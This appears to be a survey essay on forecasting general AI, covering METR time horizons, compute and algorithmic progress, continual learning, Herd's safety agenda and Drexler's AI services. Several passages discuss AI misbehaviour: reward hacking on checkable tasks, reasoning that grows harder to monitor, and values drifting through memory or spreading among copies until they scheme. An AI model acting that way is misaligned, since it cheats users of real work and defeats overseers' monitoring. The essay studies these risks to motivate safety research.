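|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 3 | 21 months | 12 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 5.1 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 8.6 | 61 months | 35 months |

The example starts from a real measurement, METR's (2026) time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she guessed 24 because recent progress had looked faster, with an 80th percentile of 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that by early March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and her forecast already felt much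 too conservative.

METR updated its chart in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Astra came out ten months after Opus 4.5, and the three doublings between them fit the reported rate, though two models are too few to establish one. If that pace continued, models could finish tasks that take a working month about seven months after Astra, in spring 2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate in 2025 for reaching that length was mid-2029, though they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 pointed to 2027.

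### How much the measured trends can show

Horizon estimates for individual models are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the one for Opus 4.6 from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models were solving so much of the test that few tasks remained hard enough to tell them apart. Before the November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Choices of analysis also affected the estimates more near the top of the test's range. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons, some of them fell by up to 20 per cent.

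Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both with those errors included. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, because an error that affects all models alike does not change the slope. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89 days.

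Multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fit a curve, instead of assuming a straight line, to the relation between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons may have come from AI passing through this range. But the relation was close to a straight line elsewhere, so the flat part can't explain the growth since, from five hours to a working week.

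Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so whether progress is "exponential" or "slowing" can depend on the measure. This weakens claims about acceleration more than it weakens forecasts of particular achievements, because a forecast that an AI will finish a certain week-long project by a certain date can come true or fail regardless of the measure.

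The tasks also leave things out, which is a harder problem for a forecast of *general* AI. Nearly all of METR's original tasks have answers that software can score, and the people who set the times had no prior context. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. An "eight-hour" task might therefore take an insider about half an hour to an hour and a half. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. But their scores on messier tasks improved at a similar rate to their scores on tidier ones, which is evidence against the idea that progress is limited to tidy tests.

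*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks for the November update. One required models to design new evaluations for METR. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. That improvement is too recent, and the scale too coarse, to fit a doubling time.

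The research institute Epoch AI finds much the same pattern in other measures. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several kinds of curve predicted data withheld from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Epoch's Capabilities Index puts models that took different tests on one scale by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty. Epoch AI found that the top score on the index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

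But models' abilities are uneven, which a single score doesn't show. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 on the mathematical part of the index and 164 on software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The trends support confident forecasts about work that software can check, but much weaker forecasts about work that requires judgment.

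### Resource limits, and gains from better algorithms

If present methods are enough, the remaining barriers are mostly limits on power, chips, data and money. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, taking into account electricity, chip production, the supply of data, and the delays that arise when very many chips exchange results. It concluded that a run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits, and developers would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

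The computation used in training had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would use more than a hundred times GPT-4's estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 each used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, in many cases far fewer. That is less than five times GPT-4's total and less than a two-thousandth of Epoch's ceiling for 2030. Yet some of these models were the most capable in the world when they were released.

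Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The scaling law can accommodate this with one more term:

$$L = E + a(AC)^{-b}$$

$A$ is algorithmic efficiency, or how much more each operation achieves than it did in a base year. A forecaster who tracks only $C$ assumes that $A$ stays fixed or grows at a known rate. If $A$ supplies most of the growth, forecasts based on computation will predict a given capability too late, and a legal threshold based on computation will miss models that reach that capability with less computation than the threshold.

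Resource shortages then matter less, though they can still slow progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, and training computation stops growing. The millionfold gain in effective compute from the earlier example would take about 12.6 years instead of six.

That calculation treats $A$ and $C$ as independent, which they aren't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. If computation stopped growing, some algorithmic gains would never appear. Developers also need computation to run experiments to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

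The gains called "algorithmic" also include improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In their small test runs, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better models and training methods for a 3.7-fold gain. The largest of those runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$, so the proportions may be different at full size. But the result suggests that developers can improve their data, though they can also run out of it.

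Kaplan's statement both helps and complicates the case for this view. Progress doesn't have to wait for the next hundredfold increase in electricity. But much of it comes from research, and forecasters can't count future ideas as they can count power stations under construction. The trend can still be smooth if it is the sum of many small discoveries, though it then depends on how fast people, and increasingly AIs, keep making them.

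### Prosaic alignment

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "prosaic AGI" to general AI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He argued that making it safe should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He wasn't certain it would be built, but he put the chance at more than 10 per cent and thought that was enough to justify the focus.

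Christiano expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that someone can calculate, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into such a reward. He gave the example of an automated company trained to maximise profit, which might make better and cheaper products than its human competitors but also become better at extortion, manipulation and influencing governments. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they kept effective control of it.

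He gave several reasons to start at once. Most proposals for aligning a learning system don't depend much on the details of its design, so not knowing those details is a poor reason to wait. Even in the worst case, where every possible design needs its own solution, researchers can work on the likeliest one. If that design has probability $p$, knowing in advance which design will be used would speed them up by a factor of at most $1/p$, or fourfold if $p$ is one quarter.

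Timing strengthens the case. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. Early arrival also made prosaic AGI more likely, since there would be less time for new ideas. If the chance of early arrival is one in four, it accounts for $2.5 / (2.5 + 0.75)$, or 77 per cent, of the expected value of that hour, so a path can deserve most of the attention even if it isn't the most probable.

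Christiano also expected some of the work to carry over if AGI turned out differently, because any successor would probably use many of the same techniques. The main opponents were researchers, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought it was probably infeasible to align a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that no solution exists, and that if someone did, it would be worth knowing early because the world would have to rely on coordination to avoid building such systems. In 2016, MIRI itself presented an agenda for the case where AGI resembles present machine learning. The first problem it listed was that people may find an advanced system's actions hard to evaluate.

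Ten years later, that problem follows from the measured trends. Reinforcement learning works best, and AIs improve fastest, on tasks where software can check the answer. A system trained this way may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. Researchers who accept this view have good reason to study how people, with AI help, can supervise work they can't check alone, and how to detect when AIs cheat on tests. They can also study present models' internal workings and written reasoning, expecting the findings to apply to later models.

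However, the tasks on which METR found models weak include designing evaluations, which is part of safety research. If this weakness persists, AI will speed up capabilities work more than the safety work that has to keep pace with it.

Measured trends can also give safety research deadlines. Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Kaplan welcomes the data but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which he regards as the main source of recent gains, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A laboratory could therefore stay below the limit while its models became much more capable. Loss on OpenAI's own curve barely moved in the years when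 reasoning models appeared, which supports Kaplan's view.

### Plateaus and changes of method

Critics object that a trend describes what has already happened, so it can't reveal a coming plateau. The mathematics of the logistic curve, which growth towards a ceiling often follows, supports them. Its growth rate at height $H$ is $r(1 - H/K)$, where $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ the initial rate. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10 per cent. A doubling time of 207 days would lengthen to 230, which is still inside Kwa and colleagues' interval. The data could therefore show almost no sign of a plateau at ten times the present horizon. METR chose an exponential partly because it had seen no sign of slowing, and it notes that small changes in the early data can change a logistic curve's ceiling enormously.

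Defenders can reply that this argument could have been used at any time, to predict a halt at two minutes as readily as at two days. A critic needs a reason to expect progress to stop at a particular point. Forecasters who trusted the long-run trend have also predicted too little progress, as Cotra did in January 2026. One possible cause of a steeper trend is that AI now speeds up its own development. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this is happening at Anthropic.

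That is a good reply to the worry about plateaus, but a change of method is harder to answer. Defenders can point out that time horizons kept growing when reasoning models took over from pretraining as the main source of progress, so the trend doesn't depend on any one technique. But for the same reason, we can't use it to predict which technique comes next. We can use it to forecast what AIs will be able to do in a year, but not how they will do it, and much safety research depends on how. Horizons continued to double in 2026, while OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. Someone who extended METR's line in January could have foreseen a model of roughly Astra's ability by the end of the year, but not that its reasoning would be harder to monitor.

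## The view that language models need added memory and self-management

People who hold this second view try to forecast AGI's design, which trend lines don't show. They expect AGI to have a language model at its core, plus abilities that today's models lack or have only weakly. The main one is continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones. The others are the ability to plan coherently over weeks and the ability to notice one's own mistakes.

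METR's comparison of contractors with a codebase's regular maintainers gives a rough idea of how much continual learning helps. The maintainers were many times faster, presumably in large part because of what they had learned on the job. Even a very capable model starts each task as a newcomer if it loses what it learned when a session ends.

### Comparing models with people

Researchers who hold this view usually forecast by listing the abilities that make up human intelligence, testing models on each, and treating the abilities with low scores as barriers. The list comes from psychology, whereas Cremer got her barriers by asking experts what deep learning couldn't do.

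Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this view in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over decades using factor analysis. Factor analysis identifies groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together, and psychologists infer that each group draws on a common ability.

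The result is ten domains worth 10 points each, so a score of 100 per cent means AGI. Graders assess a model by hand on described tasks, using the best tests available at the time. In long-term memory storage, a model can earn four points for forming associations, such as applying a user's preferences without a reminder, three for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three for exact recall. In a typical question, the model has to recall the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before.

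| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

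Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained, 10 came from seeing and hearing and 13 from reasoning and mathematics. It gained nothing in long-term memory storage or retrieval. Both models scored zero on every part of storage. In retrieval, they produced ideas fluently but got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models. The 57 per cent is therefore well out of date as a description of the best AI, and the official scores don't show whether newer models still score zero for memory storage.

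The total score can also hide the memory deficit it was meant to reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent with no memory storage and still suffer from a disabling "amnesia", so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because they let fast processing make up for an inability to retain anything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that don't allow this, such as the geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, rescaled to percentages, are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but their geometric mean is 1.9, and it is above zero only because the calculation replaces the zero with a tiny positive number.

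Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, used the gaps to forecast progress. They classed the remaining work as ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models, or a "paradigm shift" like the transformer. They judged that ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except continual learning, which needed a standard breakthrough. On part of a spatial-reasoning test, for instance, the score had risen from 43.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 70.8 for GPT-5, against a human average of 88.9. They were less convincing about intuitive physics, where the best models did barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. For improvement there, Khoja and Hiscott relied on general progress.

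Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had increased his confidence. A model with full marks in every other area would still need more than half marks for memory storage to score above 95 per cent, so the forecast depends on the breakthrough.

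The gap method assumes that a general system needs the abilities that people need. Hendrycks and colleagues warn forecasters about "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't remember code from one day to the next might keep the whole codebase in its context window. They consider such workarounds brittle. But a workaround that is good enough removes the barrier in practice, even if the model scores poorly on a test designed for humans.

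A test designed for humans can also miss a gap in a model's abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, which the definition illustrates with a puzzle about fitting three cities and a meeting into a 14-day trip. Planning a trip is much easier than pursuing a goal for months while circumstances change. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) report in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that agents still depend on goals and workflows that people specify, and can't reliably recognise their own uncertainty or detect failures in their reasoning. In one experiment they cite, many models struggled to revise a conclusion when given new information.

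### Why learning during use is hard

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters, also called its weights, when training ends. They can let the model keep learning by training it further on data from its use, but the same parameters store everything it has already learned, so changing them for one purpose affects others.

Suppose $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the error on a new task, the direction in parameter space in which that error rises fastest. Training takes a small step of size $\eta$ the opposite way. The error on an old task then changes by approximately

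$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the new lesson also improves the old skill, but if they point in opposing directions, the old skill gets worse. A well-trained model starts with $g_{\text{old}}$ close to zero, so the first step does little harm. As the steps add up, the old error begins to rise, and nothing corrects it if training no longer includes the old examples. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

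*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the remedies. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, remove the part of each update that conflicts with those tasks, or give each new task its own parameters. With a small proportion of old text in the mix, models of up to 10 billion parameters learned from large new bodies of text while forgetting almost nothing they had already learned.

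How much a model forgets also depends on the type of training. In work that Hou and colleagues cite, forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from their original values. Training on the model's own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, tends to keep those probabilities close to where they started, while training on examples from elsewhere can move them much further.

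These successes mostly involve data that engineers have chosen and prepared. An AI learning on the job has a few experiences, many of them misleading, and has to decide which ones contain a general lesson. Brains partly solve a similar problem with two systems. The hippocampus records events quickly, then replays some of them so that the rest of the brain can absorb them slowly. Approaches to AI memory divide similarly into fast stores outside the network and slow changes inside it.

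### Four kinds of memory

The fastest approach is a long context window, which lets a model take in more text at once. Windows now reach a million tokens or more, but how well a model uses information depends on where it appears in the window, and anything beyond the limit is lost. A scaffold can summarise old material to save space, but Hou and colleagues describe how a summary may leave out the reason for a hard-won improvement, leading the agent to undo it.

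External notes last longer. Coding agents now commonly read files of project rules and reusable skills at the start of a session. Voyager, an early research system, wrote its own skills as small programs while exploring its environment and stored them for later use. Keeping external notes is probably the most widely used form of continual learning, and it lets people read and correct what the agent has learned.

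Retrieval searches a large store for passages that seem relevant and inserts them into the context. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, introduced in April 2025, appears to work this way. In a comment on Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), the writer Gwern observed that ChatGPT either had information from another session or didn't, and was "never 'in between'", whereas one would expect in-between cases if its weights had changed. Retrieval gets worse as the store fills with stale and low-quality entries, so some systems are designed to let memories fade unless later use reinforces them.

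The remaining approach changes the weights during use. Some experimental models adjust part of their own network as they process a long text, compressing the text into their parameters. Another method has a model answer the same unlabelled question many times, treats the majority answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that agree with it. Training only a small add-on, called an adapter, takes less computation and leaves the main network unchanged. Engram, a start-up whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to train into a model the kind of knowledge about a company that an employee gains over several years.

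Personal weights are also awkward to run. In the same discussion under Herd's post, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali pointed out that companies save money by sending each request to any idle machine, whereas even a small adapter ties a user to the machines that hold it.

Some people at the leading laboratories expected these problems to be solved quickly. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than people commonly assume.

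There was progress in 2026, but the surveys published late in the year don't support such a strong prediction. In August, Akinrele and colleagues found that memory was still mostly external to the model, and Hou and colleagues judged that methods for agents to improve their own notes and skills were far from mature. Google DeepMind's map of the way to superintelligence also lists continual learning as missing.

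### Whether notes and scaffolds will be enough

Hou and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much the lack of continual learning matters. Some researchers think it is the main bottleneck to AGI, and that prompts and long contexts are patches that work mainly for text-based tasks such as programming. Others regard it as a systems problem and argue that, with enough context and computation, a combination of models, notes and retrieval will behave just like something that learns.

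Hou and colleagues side mostly with the first group and give three reasons why notes and scaffolds won't suffice. First, people do much of the improving by revising the rule files and adding the tools. Second, the few systems that improve themselves without such help are not yet stable and are hard to evaluate and reproduce. Third, what an agent stores outside its weights transfers less easily than a skill in the weights, and rules written for one project are often useless in another.

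The first two objections describe the present state of the engineering and could soon be out of date. Lack of transfer is a more lasting objection. A good employee comes away from a failed project with a better sense of which projects fail, and that sense is difficult to write down. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a series of posts that Herd wrote with researchers from the safety organisation Aether, makes the related point that language models handle large amounts of interrelated detail in their context poorly, which limits how many new insights they can combine without changing their weights. Even so, the series holds that major advances in capability may not need a breakthrough in continual learning.

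Hou and colleagues conclude that notes and scaffolds already do part of the job of continual learning but don't amount to true continual learning. A forecast of capability depends on whether the job gets done, but the mechanism matters a great deal for safety, because people can read and delete a note but can't easily do either with a change spread across billions of parameters.

### Herd's forecast of the first dangerous system

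Seth Herd worked for 23 years in a laboratory that modelled how brain systems produce thought, and he now applies the same approach to AI. His 2026 research agenda is the clearest example of using a forecast of the path to general AI to choose safety problems. He wants to predict how the first AI that could take control from humanity will work, in enough detail to identify how attempts to align it would fail.

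Herd places this approach between two established kinds of safety research. One studies current models and assumes that later ones will be similar. The other develops theory about idealised agents, assuming that nobody can know what the real ones will be like. Herd thinks people can know a fair amount about them. He sees a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the first such system will be an advanced language model with faculties it now lacks: lasting memory, planning and control of its own thinking, and the ability to notice uncertainty and errors. Together these would let it pursue goals on its own for long periods.

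Herd's argument for memory is mostly economic. He asks readers to imagine hiring someone with severe amnesia, who could follow written instructions but would never learn the common errors in the data or the exceptions to the rules. Supervising them would be maddening, so developers have a strong incentive to add memory. The parts needed for memory already exist. He compares context management to human working memory, retrieval to memory for events, and further training to the slow acquisition of knowledge and skills. In 2025 he thought the main obstacle was that agents weren't competent enough to decide what to remember.

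He also expects developers to try to align the system with roughly today's methods and modest additions, such as having a separate copy of the model review each plan before the agent acts on it. These methods might have different results on a system with new faculties. One resulting research problem is whether the system's values stay stable while it learns. Another is what it will conclude if it thinks hard about its own goals. A third is its ability to notice errors, because an AI that could recognise sloppy reasoning would be less likely to produce a plausible but wrong plan for aligning its successors.

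### How a learning system may drift from its tested goals

The stability problem arises because developers test one version of a system and the public uses another. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, argues that many alignment and evaluation techniques assume a single unchanging model.

1. Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and test it in thousands of situations before release.
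2. In use, the system saves new beliefs and skills. They have to be able to affect what it does, or there would be no reason to save them.
3. Some of them change what its existing values imply. Herd gives the example of an agent that concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs. It still wants to be helpful and harmless to people, but now acts quite differently.
4. The conclusion persists. Without memory, a strange line of thought ends with the conversation. With memory, it becomes a premise for the next one.
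5. After several months, the system is acting on many beliefs that no tester has examined.

This sequence does not require a flaw in the original training. Similarly, a child who learns where meat comes from and stops eating it may have had the same concern for animals all along.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the series by Herd and his co-authors, adds several ways drift could occur. The most straightforward is that the job becomes a training environment. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but nobody selects the tasks a system encounters at work. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. An AI that learns from success in such jobs could change in the same way. The series cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated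 student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

Reflection is another way. An agent that finds that honesty and helpfulness conflict may rank one above the other and save the ranking. It may also replace many specific values with one simpler principle that seems to explain them, as some people do when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. This can improve its values or justify something terrible. Developers may encourage such reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its principles for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine and endorse its values. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd imagines a very capable and well-behaved future Claude agent doing this, and argues that its conclusions are very hard to predict because its reasoning would go far beyond the situations it was trained on.

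If many copies of an AI share a memory, one copy's conclusions can reach the rest. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that this could turn an AI that was aligned at release into one that schemes consistently. Values that favour gaining influence would be more likely to spread, because a copy that held them would have a reason to pass them on.

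Forgetting could also make a model less safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so an update that overwrites old skills can also overwrite safety training. This is the best-supported part of the argument. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark in which training models on a series of new tasks weakened both their general abilities and their safety behaviour.

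There is much less evidence for drift through beliefs and reflection. Herd points to chatbots that began to describe themselves as conscious and wanting to survive, apparently helped by ChatGPT's memory, and to long conversations between models that ended in radical statements. He says he hadn't examined these reports closely. He suggests that researchers could test the idea now by giving an agent in a text-based world an existing memory system and watching what it comes to believe.

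The kind of memory affects how serious the problem becomes. Herd and his co-authors worry most about updates that people can't read and that can move a system arbitrarily far from the version that passed its tests. If the memory is a text file, a monitor can search it for alarming conclusions, and an operator can delete them. With weight updates, developers might have to repeat some of the original character training every day and retest the system periodically, which would be expensive. In either case, testing before release would become less informative, because evaluators can't easily simulate months of connected experience. Learning could also help safety, because written memories would give monitors more to read and an AI that remembered its actions could report them more accurately.

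Because of these possibilities, the series proposes training small models with deliberately conflicting goals to see how they resolve the conflicts, finding out which written principles survive reflection, and developing methods that keep safety-critical learning in text.

### Whether a detailed forecast is too fragile

A detailed forecast can be wrong in many ways. If someone gives a 70 per cent chance to a language model at the core, 70 per cent to a certain kind of memory given that core, and 70 per cent to today's alignment methods given both, the chance that all three are right is only $0.7^3$, or about 34 per cent. Research that needs all three would probably be wasted. Herd has also been wrong about how soon simple scaffolds would become useful.

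Herd accepts that a system less like a language model could reach general AI first. He replies that much of the work doesn't depend on the details, because most of the concerns apply to any AI that is built from neural networks and keeps learning. Where the details do matter, he thinks reasoning about a specific design achieves far more than general reasoning if the forecast is right. He presents his approach as one of several bets the field should make, alongside experiments on current models and general theory.

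This reply works better for the problems than for the solutions. A system can drift from the goals it had when tested whether it learns through notes, adapters or a method not yet invented, so that problem would remain even if the forecast of the design were wrong. But searching a memory file for dangerous conclusions helps only if the important learning is in the file. The researchers behind the series seem to recognise this, since they propose forecasting whether developers will settle on text or weight updates, and *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* asks in what order the milestones of continual learning will arrive. These questions are narrower than what AGI will look like, and answering them would show which proposed safeguards are worth building.

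## The view that general ability will come from many systems working together

Some researchers expect AI to reach general ability through many systems that each do part of the work, much as an aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that no single employee could. They doubt that any single system has to be general, whereas Herd expects developers to add the missing faculties to one language model.

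### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a detailed case for this view. It starts from what AI developers actually produce, which is mostly services, meaning systems that perform bounded tasks with bounded resources. A superhuman translator, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job would still end when it had translated the text. Safety researchers at the time usually imagined superintelligence instead as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better.

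On this view, general ability comes from AI services that develop new services. AI research consists of tasks that people do, so if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can gradually automate these too. A customer who wants something no existing system can do would ask the development services for it. These services would interpret the request, build and test a system, and upgrade it after seeing how it performed. The collection would always lack some abilities, but it could acquire the ones people asked for. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", and treats "comprehensive" as the equivalent of "general" in AGI.

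Such a collection also has to send each request to the right place. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors in one many-dimensional space, as neural networks already do with words and images. If $t$ is the vector for a task and $s$ the vector for a service, a common measure of their closeness is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{t \cdot s}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}$$

This is near 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The system sends the request to the closest service. If no service is close, the development services need to build one.

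Drexler argues that nobody needs a unified agent. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job requires every ability. A self-improving agent would also have to do the equivalent of all AI research internally, which would be just as difficult even though a single agent seems simpler.

Drexler also thinks ordinary engineering leads to systems made of specialised parts. Engineers build broad systems by joining narrower ones, so a self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning and speech. They keep a product separate from the process that makes it, because a translation program doesn't need the tools for designing other AIs, and a finished product that no longer changes is easier to test. Specialisation can also appear without being planned, as in a translation network he cites, whose thousands of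 small subnetworks came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning during training.

He thought this structure would help with safety because developers could test components separately, limit the information each one received, and have independently built systems criticise one another's proposals. But he conceded that advanced services would make a dangerous unified agent easier to build, and thought it likely that someone would build one unless others actively prevented it. He also warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed.

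### The case for one integrated system

Richard Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He sympathized with the claim that AI services would replace people in most intellectual jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that services could keep competing with such a system once it existed. He thought it was hard to make powerful services individually safe, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

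Part of the problem is that many tasks don't divide cleanly. To write his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another that writes essays. Ngo accepted systems with parts but objected to requiring that people specify those parts, or even understand them, because networks that learn their own internal divisions tend to outperform networks with hand-designed ones.

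He also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in a system that can learn new tasks quickly.

Competition would also push people out of the process. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it would only slow the company down. Ngo expected firms to merge their services into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value, which Drexler agreed would be dangerous. Even without such a merger, an overseer would have to combine the services to do unfamiliar work. It would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so it might be much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

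Language models have largely supported Ngo on shared faculties. A single model now translates, writes software and proves theorems, whereas Drexler expected diminishing returns from extending one system across all human knowledge. But people deploy these models in ways that look more like Drexler's picture. In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems with many components have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. The newsletter Import AI (2026) credits him with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services.

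But the components are often copies of one general model with different instructions, which weakens the safety argument. An agent whose only job is to check invoices may run on a model that can also write malware, and giving it a narrow job doesn't remove that ability.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Drexler described a collection of systems that developers would build on purpose. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider what would happen if one formed without anyone planning it. They propose that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general, whose skills and tools complement one another. Google DeepMind's later map of pathways also includes group agents, but those consist of systems that have each already reached AGI.

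One example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for news and company filings, agent C to extract revenue and income from the filings, and agent D to write and run code that analyses the trends. Agent A then assembles the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. In a larger network, agents might find one another through directories, without a coordinator, and buy the skills they lack.

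Agents would specialise partly because a scaffold written for one field builds in knowledge of that field, which often makes the agent worse at other work. They would also specialise because the largest models are too expensive for most jobs, and businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think custom models may stay slightly cheaper even if the price of the best models falls substantially.

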